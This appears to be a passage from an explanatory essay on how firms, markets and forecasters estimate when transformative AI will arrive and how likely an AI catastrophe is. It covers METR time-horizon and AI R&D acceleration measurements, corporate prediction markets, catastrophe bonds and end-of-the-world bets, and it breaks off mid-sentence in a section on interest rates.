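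A bigger difficulty is that nobody knows how much compute transformative AI needs. If it needs 10,000 times today's effective compute instead of 100 times, the wait is 5.1 years even without delays. If it needs something that more compute cannot supply, the calculation gives no date. Outsiders cannot learn much about the date from a developer's contracts either. Anthropic's $901 billion of commitments shows that it expects to grow, but not when it expects transformative AI.

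### The length of tasks that models can complete

Developers also test what their models can do, but models soon get nearly full marks on most tests. Harder tests then replace them, and the new scores can't be compared with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that this makes ordinary test scores nearly useless for long-term forecasts. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, deals with the problem by placing easy and hard tasks on one scale, based on how long each takes a person.

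METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time a task takes humans. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. For example, a model that succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of one hour.

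The horizon measures how hard a task is, and the model usually finishes much faster than a person. The human times come from people new to the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer. An experienced employee might need much less time.

The length of task that AI models can complete has grown at a fairly steady exponential rate, so a firm can extend the trend. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Going from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour work year takes 5.6 doublings, which at that pace would take about 20 months, until mid-2028. If each doubling took twice as long, models would reach year-long tasks in spring 2030.

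Even the starting point of this forecast is uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, April 2026) reports that METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence of where it would start to fail. If the time horizon doubles every four months, going from 5 hours to 66 takes about 15 months, so a firm that knew the trend exactly could still be wrong by more than a year.

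In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The trend continued on tasks whose answers a computer can check, but models did worse on tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

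This weakness matters for a timeline because most jobs involve judgment. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR's original tasks rarely penalise mistakes or require a model to deal with anyone else, and that the people whose times set the human baseline were a small and biased sample. His conclusion that the chart reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace office workers goes too far, because a model that could not complete a one-hour programming task in 2024 and can complete a 12-hour one in 2026 has become more useful to a software company, even if the exact number of hours means little. But METR says that models do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when it is checked automatically. A firm that sells code can therefore use the trend with some confidence, but it is weak evidence about when management consulting will be automated.

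### Measures of automated research

Powerful AI could arrive sooner than any of these trends suggest if earlier systems speed up AI research. Developers therefore try to measure how much of their own research AI already does, and how much faster they are progressing as a result.

METR has proposed measuring this in money. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI model and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. The AI model is cheaper for budgets below that. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People needed about 16 hours to cut the training time by 1%, which costs about $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 a run. Two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 cut the time by about 1% and 1.5%.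 The estimated horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

This measure suits a profit-driven firm because it shows when AI costs less than human researchers. However, METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain, and a single contest may not resemble the work done at an AI developer.

Anthropic let METR look at its real research for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) on an index of benchmark scores, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up, so a forecast based only on compute plans would have missed it.

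Overall, METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed, though the increase could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the speed did double, AI added about 0.8 times the old rate, and progress without it would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

These estimates make a large difference to a timeline. A capability that was four years away at the old speed is two years away if research is now twice as fast, and between 16 and 37 months away across METR's range. If AI speeds up research further, the wait will be shorter still.

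Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures, saying in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence. Even if they were right, the company as a whole would speed up by less. If AI did half the work 12 times as fast and the other half took as long as before, the whole job would take 54% of the original time, making it only 1.8 times as fast.

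The index behind METR's estimate covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement in other work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent acceleration look larger than it is.

### Prediction markets inside companies

A firm that uses technical trends to forecast must still judge which of them will continue. It can ask its staff or outside experts for probabilities. Experts can consider things that trends leave out, such as a promising idea that nobody has tried at scale, but they may copy one another or define the same milestone differently.

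A firm can use a prediction market to combine its employees' opinions. Employees trade a contract that pays, say, $1 if a product launches by June. A price of 60 cents implies roughly a 60% chance that it will. Someone who thinks the chance is only 40% expects to gain by selling, so people with better information have a reason to correct the price.

*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) provides the best evidence on how these markets work inside companies. It studied markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries, a large producer of oil products and basic materials. Google's markets were about its own goals, such as the number of Gmail users or whether a project would finish on time. Ford's covered weekly car sales and the popularity of possible new features, and Koch's mostly covered the economy and commodity prices. The companies offered only small rewards, with Google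 spending $10,000 a quarter on prizes.

| | Google | Ford | Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2005 to September 2007 | May to December 2010 | March 2008 to January 2013 |
| Questions | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Traders | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Trades | 70,706 | 9,258 | 12,655 |
| Market's mean squared error compared with experts' | 27% lower | 26% lower | 8% to 9% lower |

Mean squared error is the average of the squared gaps between forecasts and results, so a 26% reduction means that the typical error was about 14% smaller. The Ford result is the most impressive, because the company's planning depended on its experts' sales forecasts, but it is also the least certain. The comparison covers only six car models over 13 weeks, and a gap that large could arise by chance about one time in ten. At Google and Koch, the "expert forecast" came from whoever set the ranges of possible answers for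 traders to bet on, and that person may not have tried very hard.

The markets did worse on the questions most like an AI timeline. Google's traders were much too optimistic about whether projects would finish on time. Cowgill and Zitzewitz estimate that a project the market gave a 50% chance of meeting its deadline had only about a 25% chance. People working on a project, their friends, and new employees tended to bet on its success. Traders also became more optimistic when Google's share price rose. A 2% rise raised the market prices of good outcomes by 3 to 4 percentage points, though the effect soon faded.

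Adding traders to a prediction market doesn't always add as many independent opinions. In *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, an earlier study of the Google markets, Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008) found that people who sat within a few feet of each other made strongly similar trades. Employees of an AI developer who read the same internal results and eat lunch together may likewise agree on a timeline without having reached it independently.

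Even an accurate prediction market helps a firm only if managers want to know its forecasts. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers shut down or limited a market after it forecast trouble with a project. Managers at Google instead acted on an unfavourable forecast. The company had failed for six quarters to hire a senior executive, and traders bet heavily that it would fail again. Managers changed the plan for the new team and made the hire the next quarter.

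Google later ran a second prediction market, which its founder, Schwarz, describes in *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*. In 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google began a forecasting contest on large language models. ChatGPT surprised employees close to Google's own models much less than it surprised managers. But contestants had forecast when Google would add language models to its products and how large its next model would be. Schwarz thinks executives would have wanted to know the same things about Microsoft and OpenAI. Google had knowledgeable staff, a working market and prize money, but did not use them to forecast its competitors' progress, which mattered most to it.

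Schwarz also offered the market to the teams that forecast how many computers and how much power Google's data centres would need. An error could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and most managers accepted that a market would improve accuracy. They still showed little interest, because their own success depended more on producing forecasts that other teams could follow and adjust. Managers can therefore have little incentive to improve a forecast even when its accuracy matters greatly to the company's finances. In 2024, Anthropic announced an internal prediction market aimed at decision-makers.

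### Forecasts and outcomes in 2025 and 2026

Developers have recently underestimated their own growth. In October 2025, Anthropic projected annualised revenue of $20–26 billion for 2026, according to Transformer's *A deal not worth making*. By November 2026 the figure was about $81 billion, three to four times as much. Anthropic was forecasting demand from its own customers only a year ahead, and it had strong reasons to get the forecast right. Underestimating demand can leave a firm short of computing power, as Anthropic was in late 2025.

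Forecasts of research speed were also too low. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to make research 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026, and that METR's team did not expect much acceleration either. METR later estimated that AI made research about twice as fast. Anthropic had trouble judging even how much AI was already speeding up its research. It has set itself a threshold at which AI would speed up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that in August the company did not believe its models had reached this threshold. METR's best estimate for October was right at the threshold, but the uncertainty is too wide to show that Anthropic had crossed it.

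Some forecasts have overestimated the length of the tasks that AI can complete in everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* and extensions of METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. The tasks that models completed in real research were much shorter than the forecasts implied. Between June and October 2026, the length of the tasks that OpenAI's models could complete with 80% reliability also grew much more slowly than predicted. Naam had hardly any comparable data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration.

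thezvi calculates that research at Anthropic is speeding up several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, while Naam finds that AI is falling far behind it on real tasks. Both could be right, because AI can speed up a developer's research by doing many short tasks quickly, even if it can't manage a long project alone. A firm trying to improve its timeline therefore has to decide which kind of progress brings transformative AI, rather than simply move every date forward or back.

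### Who has the information

Developers know things about AI progress that nobody else does. When METR examined Anthropic, the company had three unreleased models that were better than any it had sold. It had finished training them between July and October. thezvi points out that someone who looked only at the public models could reasonably argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump. The acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included.

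Outsiders cannot fully check this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He also accepted that most research happens inside the leading companies, which makes it hard for others to tell how fast it is going.

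However, a developer has this advantage only for its own work. Anthropic can see its own unreleased models but not OpenAI's, and either company could be the first to build transformative AI. A developer relies on published results, rumours and people it hires from rivals to learn about progress elsewhere.

Hedge funds can hire good forecasters and buy data on chip orders and data-centre construction. But much of what they know about AI capabilities is public. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that Wall Street investors study METR's public chart closely. A fund gains little from a chart its competitors also read, and it may learn of a better model months after the developer does.

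Insurers need a less ambitious forecast. If a policy lasts a year, the insurer only has to judge what models might do in that year, and it can change the price or the terms at renewal. An insurer might also ask a developer for private test results before agreeing to provide cover, which a hedge fund can't do.

An ordinary firm knows its own work better than any developer does. A law firm can test each new model on 50 old cases and count how many it handles properly, including the messy parts that METR's tasks leave out. From the results, the firm may learn how soon it should change its hiring, though not when transformative AI will arrive.

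Most firms also have little reason to pay for a more precise timeline. Suppose a software company can spend $20 million on a product that will bring in $30 million over ten years, or only $5 million if powerful AI makes it obsolete early. The product is worth building unless the chance of early obsolescence exceeds 40%, since 0.6 × $30 million + 0.4 × $5 million = $20 million. Research that raised the company's estimate of that chance from 10% to 30% would not change its decision, even if the finding were important to everyone else.

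### How fundraising and recruitment can bend a published timeline

A company that needs money has a reason to publish a short timeline. In the earlier example of a $100 billion project, a ten-year delay turned an expected profit into a loss, but a five-year delay would still leave an expected profit of $13 billion. An executive who thinks both delays are plausible would find it much easier to raise money by talking about the shorter one.

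Recruitment has similar effects, even if nobody exaggerates. People who expect powerful AI soon are more likely to apply to a company that is trying to build it. They may also accept more of their pay in shares, because they expect them to rise. The company's staff therefore sincerely expect powerful AI sooner than equally skilled people elsewhere do. The optimism of new employees at Google suggests that some of this difference would fade with experience, but a fast-growing company always has many new employees.

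Other incentives lead firms to state longer timelines. A company might play down its progress to avoid regulation or to keep rivals from speeding up. Once it is publicly traded, investors can sue it over misleading claims, so its lawyers have a reason to prefer vague dates. Anthropic's revenue projection was far too low, so a company that benefits from optimism does not always publish optimistic numbers.

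Published targets need particular care because a company may choose a date to motivate people. OpenAI, for example, says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028. Google advised its staff to set goals they would meet about 65% of the time. If OpenAI followed the same advice, it would expect to miss about a third of its dates, and it would miss more if its staff were as optimistic as Google's early traders.

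Commercial incentives can also influence the measurements used to forecast AI timelines. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed for the best time-horizon scores. Developers can train their models heavily on tasks that a computer can check, which may raise the scores faster than it improves the models' performance on ordinary work. An investor who relied on the scores would then expect transformative AI too soon, even if every published score was accurate.

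The best check on a company's published forecasts is to compare them with decisions that would cost it money if it were wrong. Signing a ten-year lease on an office building, for example, suggests that a firm expects to need human staff for some time, though this is weak evidence if the firm could easily sublet the building.

### Quarterly forecasts and a single unprecedented event

A firm that forecasts its sales every quarter soon finds out whether it was right. Suppose two employees forecast whether 40 projects will finish on time. One gives every project a 70% chance and the other gives each a 50% chance. If 20 finish on time, that result is about 33 times as likely under the second employee's probabilities as under the first's. Their manager has good reason to trust the second employee more.

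Now suppose the two employees forecast transformative AI, and the first gives it a 10% chance of arriving each year while the second gives it 30%. After three years without it, the record favours the first employee by only about 2 to 1 (0.9³ ÷ 0.7³). If it arrives in the fourth year, that year favours the second employee by 3 to 1, which brings the whole record to about 1.4 to 1 in the second's favour. Transformative AI will arrive only once, so the manager can't test them on another arrival and still can't tell who is the better forecaster.

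Repetition helped the corporate markets considerably. The best-calibrated were Koch's, which ran for almost five years and whose traders averaged over 200 trades each. The worst-calibrated were Ford's markets on new car features, which Cowgill and Zitzewitz could follow for only 15 days. At Google, the early biases had largely disappeared after two and a half years, as experienced traders bet against them and unsuccessful ones dropped out. Traders cannot gain that kind of experience in forecasting when powerful AI will arrive, because it will arrive only once.

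A firm can make the problem easier by forecasting intermediate milestones. Each quarter, it could predict how long a task its models will complete, how much research they will speed up, and how many customers will let them work unsupervised. It would quickly find out if it was wrong. It would still have to guess how these milestones relate to a transformed economy and whether something will block progress between them. METR looked for such obstacles at Anthropic and saw no major ones for the next 12 months. But Infobae reports that METR's understanding of them changed several times during the investigation and that it was not confident in this conclusion.

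Success on one milestone may also be a poor guide to how long the next will take. Schwarz describes two challenges that the Google co-founder Larry Page set for the company's self-driving car project, now Waymo. In 2009, Page gave the team two years to drive ten different 100-mile routes in California autonomously, and it finished three months early. In 2015, he asked for 1,000 driverless passenger rides a week within a year. Five years later, Waymo was providing between 50 and 200 a week.

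## Why a correct forecast of catastrophe rarely pays

A forecaster with no track record can still bet money on their beliefs, and markets usually attract good forecasts because people can profit from them. This incentive fails for the worst disasters, because someone who correctly predicted an AI catastrophe might be dead or have nobody left to collect from.

### How markets reward a correct prediction

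Suppose a contract sells for $40 and pays $100 if regulators approve a new drug. A trader who thinks the chance of approval is 60% buys 250 contracts for $10,000, and she receives $25,000 if they approve it. Her buying also moves the price towards her estimate, as it would in a company's prediction market.

Over many such bets, traders who judge well gain money and can place larger bets, while those who judge badly run out of money. The price therefore comes to depend mostly on people who have been right before.

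A correct forecast of catastrophe makes money only if someone can pay after the event, someone is there to collect, and the money still buys something. A catastrophe can prevent all three.

Suppose the contract instead pays $100 if an AI disaster happens this year, and a buyer thinks this is 10% likely. If it does happen, there is a 50% chance that the seller can still pay and, independently, a 50% chance that the buyer is still alive. She would collect in 10% × 50% × 50% = 2.5% of cases, so the contract is worth $2.50 to her. A seller who shares her beliefs would accept that price, because he also expects to pay in only 2.5% of cases. Someone who read the price as a probability would estimate the risk at 2.5%, a quarter of what both traders believe.

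| What happens in a disaster that both traders think 10% likely | Value of the contract | Probability the price suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Both survive and the seller can pay | $10 | 10% |
| The buyer survives, and the seller has a 50% chance of being able to pay | $5 | 5% |
| Each has a 50% chance, independently | $2.50 | 2.5% |
| The same, and everything costs twice as much | $1.25 | 1.25% |
| Humanity dies out | $0 | 0% |

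Multiplying the price by four does not reliably correct for this. If the buyer and seller always survived or failed together, the contract would be worth $5. Money can also matter more after a disaster. If the buyer had lost her savings and valued each dollar three times as much as today, the $2.50 contract would be worth $7.50 to her.

A contract that pays out if humanity goes extinct is worthless to its buyer whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 90%, because nobody would be alive to collect. The seller keeps the price and never has to pay, so money moves towards people who ignore the risk. A fund that spent 1% of its assets each year on such contracts would have 18% less after twenty years than an otherwise identical fund that bought none.

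### Rare disasters in financial markets

In 2007, traders bought and sold something close to the contract in the example. The London Review of Books article *End-of-the-World Trade* describes insurance that would pay out only if about half of North America's leading investment-grade companies, or a third of Europe's, defaulted on their debts. The only cause one banker could think of was "a revolutionary Marxist government in Washington". Cover of $10 million normally cost $2,000 to $3,000 a year, which suggests a yearly chance of a payout of about one in 4,000. By November 2007, the price had risen tenfold.

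Neither price was a good guide to the chance of disaster. Buyers had no reason to expect the sellers to survive a disaster, and some bought from bond insurers that would almost certainly have gone bankrupt long before paying. Buyers wanted the cover because they had to show they had offset certain risks before they could count the profits on other deals towards that year's bonuses. The price rose partly because investors who had borrowed heavily had to abandon their positions, and few people were willing to sell new cover. At times the price implied that if one leading company defaulted, almost all of them would.

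Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2008) argue in *Economic Catastrophe Bonds* that investors had charged far too little for the risk of losses that occur only in an economic catastrophe. Suppose two bonds each have a 1% chance of default, but one could default at any time and the other only in a depression. Both would get the same rating if it were based only on the chance of default, but investors should want a higher return on the second, because it would default when money is scarcest. Coval and colleagues studied top-rated investments that would lose money only if many companies defaulted together. They estimated that investors could have earned four to five times as much above the return on a safe bond by taking comparable risks in share-index options.

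That result is disputed. *Do Rare Events Explain CDX Tranche Spreads?* presents a model that can explain these prices before and during the crisis. It also cites a 2012 critique by Collin-Dufresne, Goldstein and Yang, who objected to how Coval and colleagues handled the timing of defaults.

*Credit Expansion and Neglected Crash Risk* (Baron and Xiong, 2017) provides broader evidence from bank shares in 20 developed economies between 1920 and 2012. Crashes became more likely after bank lending had grown quickly. If shareholders had recognised the danger, they would have paid less for the shares and earned higher average returns as compensation. Instead, after the fastest 5% of lending booms, bank shares returned on average 37.3% less than a safe investment over the next three years. This shortfall remained statistically significant when Baron and Xiong grouped the booms into 19 historical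 episodes.

Shareholders could have profited from predicting these crashes, since they and the stock market survived. They also had many earlier booms to learn from. Investors in AI would gain less from predicting an AI catastrophe, and they have no earlier one to study.

### Bonuses, false alarms and track records

Employees can profit from a risk even when their company loses by taking it. Suppose a trader at a bank sells disaster insurance for $10 million a year, with a 2% yearly chance of a $1 billion payout. The bank loses $10 million a year on average. The trader receives a tenth of the premiums as a bonus, $1 million a year, and has an 82% chance of going ten years without a payout. Even if the bank held back each bonus for five years and cancelled it if a payout occurred, he would have a 90% chance of keeping it. To give him the right incentive, the bank would also have to charge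 him a tenth of any payout, which would be $100 million, more than he could pay.

An executive at an AI developer who earns a bonus for launching models quickly is in a similar position. The company could take the bonus back after a moderate accident, but not after one that destroyed the company or killed everyone involved.

Bad bonuses are only part of the problem. Baron and Xiong note that bank shareholders missed the danger too, so bankers were not taking risks against their wishes. They also cite a study of the US housing bubble, which found that people who worked in mortgage finance bought second homes more eagerly than comparison groups and did worse as a result. These employees seem to have believed that prices would hold up. Changing how a company pays its managers won't help much if nobody there believes in the danger.

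An employee who believes a forecast of catastrophe may still keep quiet. Suppose a safety manager thinks a new model has a 2% chance of causing an accident that would cost the company $500 billion. Fixing the fault would delay the launch and cost $5 billion. She should recommend the delay, because it would avoid an expected loss of $10 billion. But her colleagues will see the lost $5 billion, not the accident she may have prevented. If she says nothing, there is a 98% chance that no accident will reveal her mistake. Senior managers could protect her by judging her reasons instead of the outcome, but Cowgill and Zitzewitz knew of four companies where senior managers restricted or closed a prediction market after it forecast trouble.

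Investment firms may have little reason to look for such dangers either. A commenter on an essay by Chow and colleagues argues that funds reward analysts for choosing investments that rise in value, and that no client pays them to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%. The commenter claims no expertise and gives no data, but the argument is plausible, because an analyst who got the answer right could not show the client a better return.

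Forecasting contests also have trouble rewarding this work. Many use the Brier score, the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, where lower is better. If a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, a person who always forecasts 2% has an average score of 0.0196, while a person who always calls it impossible scores 0.0200, which is barely worse. The second person also has the better score until the first disaster. If that disaster is extinction, nobody will be left to score the forecasts afterwards.

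Organisers could instead look for people who forecast other things well and trust their views on catastrophe. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested this in 2022 with 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the first 38 questions with known answers and their views on long-term risks.

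The two groups were about equally accurate overall, but both underestimated AI progress. Experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to the progress that occurred on four AI benchmarks, and superforecasters had given 9.7%. Individual participants were also no more accurate than a simple rule that predicted no change. The institute says this was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. An organiser who chose advisers on catastrophe by these scores might therefore favour people who rarely expect anything unusual.

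### Bets paid in advance

*Betting on bad futures* describes a 2012 suggestion by the economist Garett Jones that people who disagree about the end of the world can still bet on it if the pessimist receives the money first. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects AI to end the world. Caplan writes in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* that he paid $100 immediately, and that Yudkowsky must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that humans do not control has ended the world by 1 January 2030. If the world does end by then, Yudkowsky will have had an extra $100 to spend beforehand.

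Caplan (2026) reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that Greg Colburn accepted the same terms for larger sums in 2026. Colburn received $250 and will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives until 2030. If he has four years to repay and discounts future money at 5% a year, the $500 is equivalent to $411 today. The bet is then worth taking only if he thinks the chance of extinction is above 39%.

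But even someone that pessimistic should prefer a bank loan to the bet if they can get one at 8% a year above inflation. A $250 loan at that rate would cost $340 to repay after four years, and a bank cannot collect after extinction either, so the loan is better however likely they think extinction is. Caplan himself treats the 2017 bet mainly as a wager that real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) will stay below 5.5%, because at 5.5% he could have doubled his money in 13 years without the bet.

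We can therefore infer little from these bets about how likely the two sides think extinction is. People also take them for other reasons. According to the 2017 terms, Yudkowsky wants the world to survive and is trying to exploit Caplan's record of winning bets.

Caplan argues that people who truly expected AI to end the world would borrow heavily to enjoy their last years, and says he has never met anyone who claimed to be doing so. This argument has some force against someone who is nearly certain of extinction. But someone who puts the chance at 20% thinks there is an 80% chance of having to repay the debt, and may prefer to spend money on preventing the disaster.

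Unlike an ordinary contract, prepayment gives a pessimist some reward for being right about extinction. The reward is small because it is only extra spending before the end. A pessimist who turns out to be right never becomes rich enough to place larger bets and move the price. For a survivable disaster, prepayment protects the pessimist if the optimist goes bankrupt, but the optimist has to trust the pessimist to repay years later if nothing happens.

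### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond deals with both sides' fear that the other will not pay. Investors hand over their money up front, and a separate company holds it in safe assets. If a stated disaster happens, that money pays for the damage and the investors lose it. Otherwise, they get it back, having earned high interest in the meantime. Insurers use these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes.

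In the opening example, holding the money in advance would double the contract's value from $2.50 to $5. *Catastrophe Bonds, Reinsurance, and the Optimal Collateralization of Risk-Transfer* (Lakdawalla and Zanjani, 2012) similarly finds that catastrophe bonds can help the customers whom an insurer's bankruptcy would hurt most. The assets also have to keep their value, and even government bonds might not after a disaster that brought down the government.

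AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that frontier developers issue such bonds. It assumes that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year. They would want interest to cover that loss, plus another four to six times that amount for taking such an uncertain risk, so the developer would pay 10% to 14% a year. Someone who read a 12% interest rate as the yearly chance of losing the money would overestimate that chance sixfold. Investors in older catastrophe bonds have wanted two to five times the expected loss on top of the loss itself. At those multiples, a 12% rate would imply an expected loss of 2% to 4% a year.

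Investors want this extra return partly because an AI disaster would probably also lower AI share prices. Hurricane bonds don't have this drawback because hurricanes have little effect on the stock market. The proposal suggests that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares.

If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the bonds could provide $350–500 million of cover. According to the proposal, that could grow to $3–5 billion. The lower range would help after a serious cyberattack, but $500 million is a thousandth of the cost of the $500 billion accident in the safety manager's example.

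The bond also needs a clear rule for when investors lose their money. Waiting for a court to award damages is accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, would allow quick payment, but it is hard to choose one that reliably indicates a catastrophe. The rule could instead depend on AI losses across the whole industry, which avoids arguments over which developer was responsible but makes careful developers share the cost with careless ones.

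According to the proposal, if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, this would suggest that the danger was greater than developers had assumed. But investors might also stay away because they couldn't estimate the danger. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* identifies the shortage of past losses as the main obstacle to insuring AI, because investors usually estimate risk from records of past losses.

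The bonds could still make developers more careful. Under the proposal, an independent index would rate each developer's safety, and safer developers would pay less interest. On $100 million of cover, cutting the rate from 14% to 10% would save $4 million a year. That would pay for some extra testing, but not for a long delay to a profitable model.

Investors have no reason to charge more because of extinction risk, since a catastrophe bond and a government bond would be equally worthless if humanity died out. The proposal claims that its bonds would make extinction less likely too. That could be true if the same precautions prevent both extinction and survivable disasters, but the bonds would not reward a precaution that prevented only extinction. *AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) proposes similar bonds for present-day AI systems and leaves existential threats aside,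 which is a better fit for what bonds can do.

### Contracts on warning events

Traders could also bet on smaller events that might come before a catastrophe, such as an AI agent doing $1 billion of damage. Both sides would very probably survive to settle the bet, so good forecasters could make money and the price would be a reasonable guide to the event's probability.

The price of a contract on a billion-dollar AI accident would be a much weaker guide to the chance of catastrophe than to the chance of the accident itself. Suppose the price implies a 20% chance of such an accident this year. If one in twenty of these accidents leads to a catastrophe, the risk of catastrophe by this route is 1%. If one in five does, the risk is 4%. Traders in the contract have no reason to work out which figure is right, and the price leaves out any catastrophe that happens without such an accident first.

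Ordinary bets can also cover large changes that people expect to survive. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet on whether AI will dramatically change the world economy, for better or worse, by the end of 2044. One of the ways Karnofsky can win $5,000 involves a fourfold rise in world output. Both men can reasonably expect to be able to settle the bet, although $5,000 might matter less to Karnofsky in a much richer world.

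Traders can even profit from growing fear of a disaster that never comes. Suppose someone bought the 2007 insurance at a fixed $2,500 a year, and new buyers later paid $25,000 a year. If the contract had four years left, it would save a new owner $22,500 a year, so its holder could sell it for up to $90,000. But the holder would profit only if other people became frightened in time. If the disaster is extinction, whoever holds the contract last gets nothing, so buying it makes sense only for someone who expects to resell it first. A trader who expects a catastrophe with no earlier alarm cannot make money this way.

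### Scoring forecasters against one another

A funder can pay for forecasts of extinction without waiting to see who was right. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing forecasters with strong records into two separate groups. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast, and those who come closest win a prize. If everyone expects the others to research the question carefully, each person's best strategy is to do the same.

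People could also agree on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize only if they all give the same estimate of pandemic deaths over the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious research. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if everyone knows that one of them will always do serious research, and expects careful research to lead to the same answer, the others have to do it too.

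They tested the method on ten questions about short-term outcomes, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases. In the table, zero is the average error of people who had no reward for accuracy, and lower numbers mean smaller errors.

| Group | People | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for accuracy | 433 | −0.34 |
| Rewarded for matching the real outcome | 423 | −0.53 |
| Rewarded for matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 |
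| Superforecasters, rewarded for matching the real outcome | 17 | −0.87 |

Matching superforecasters' estimates worked almost as well as matching the truth, though it did slightly worse on a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates.

This is encouraging, but the test avoided the hardest part of the problem, which is that neither group would ever learn the answer to a question about extinction. The superforecasters were trying to predict real outcomes that everyone would know within weeks. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) notes that the experiment was therefore closer to scoring people against a reliable substitute for the truth than to having two groups predict each other.

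The 2022 tournament came closer to that situation by asking participants to predict one another's forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the 20% of superforecasters who were best at this put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, compared with 7% for the worst 20%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that people who predicted others well probably understood the opposing arguments better. But someone with a typical opinion can also predict others well by assuming that others share it, so these scores don't show that the lower estimates are closer to the truth.

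The choice of forecasters also affects the estimate. *The Extinction Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters did not converge on most categories of risk, even after discussing them together with prizes at stake. Two groups of experts scored against each other might therefore settle on a much higher estimate than two groups of superforecasters. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) recommends using this kind of scoring alongside ordinary accuracy scores, which is safer than relying on it alone.

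AI developers would also have the problem that much of the best evidence is secret. A forecaster has no reason to use information that the other group lacks, since it would move her forecast away from theirs. Karger and colleagues suggest using large groups, because if each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a fact, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. But outsiders have almost no chance of finding the test results of an unreleased model. A developer could draw both groups from its own staff, who can see the results, but they would probably share the company's optimism, and the scoring would reward them for keeping it.

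## What interest rates and share prices reveal about AI and its risks

People who expect the world to end soon cannot profit much from being right, but they may still save less. If enough people did, lenders would become scarce and interest rates would rise. In January 2023, Chow and colleagues argued that long-term interest rates are therefore the best evidence on AI timelines that doesn't require a detailed model of how AI will develop.

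### How beliefs about AI affect the real interest rate

The real interest rate is what a lender earns after inflation. Suppose a woman can either spend $100 now or lend it for a year. She may want extra money back for several reasons:

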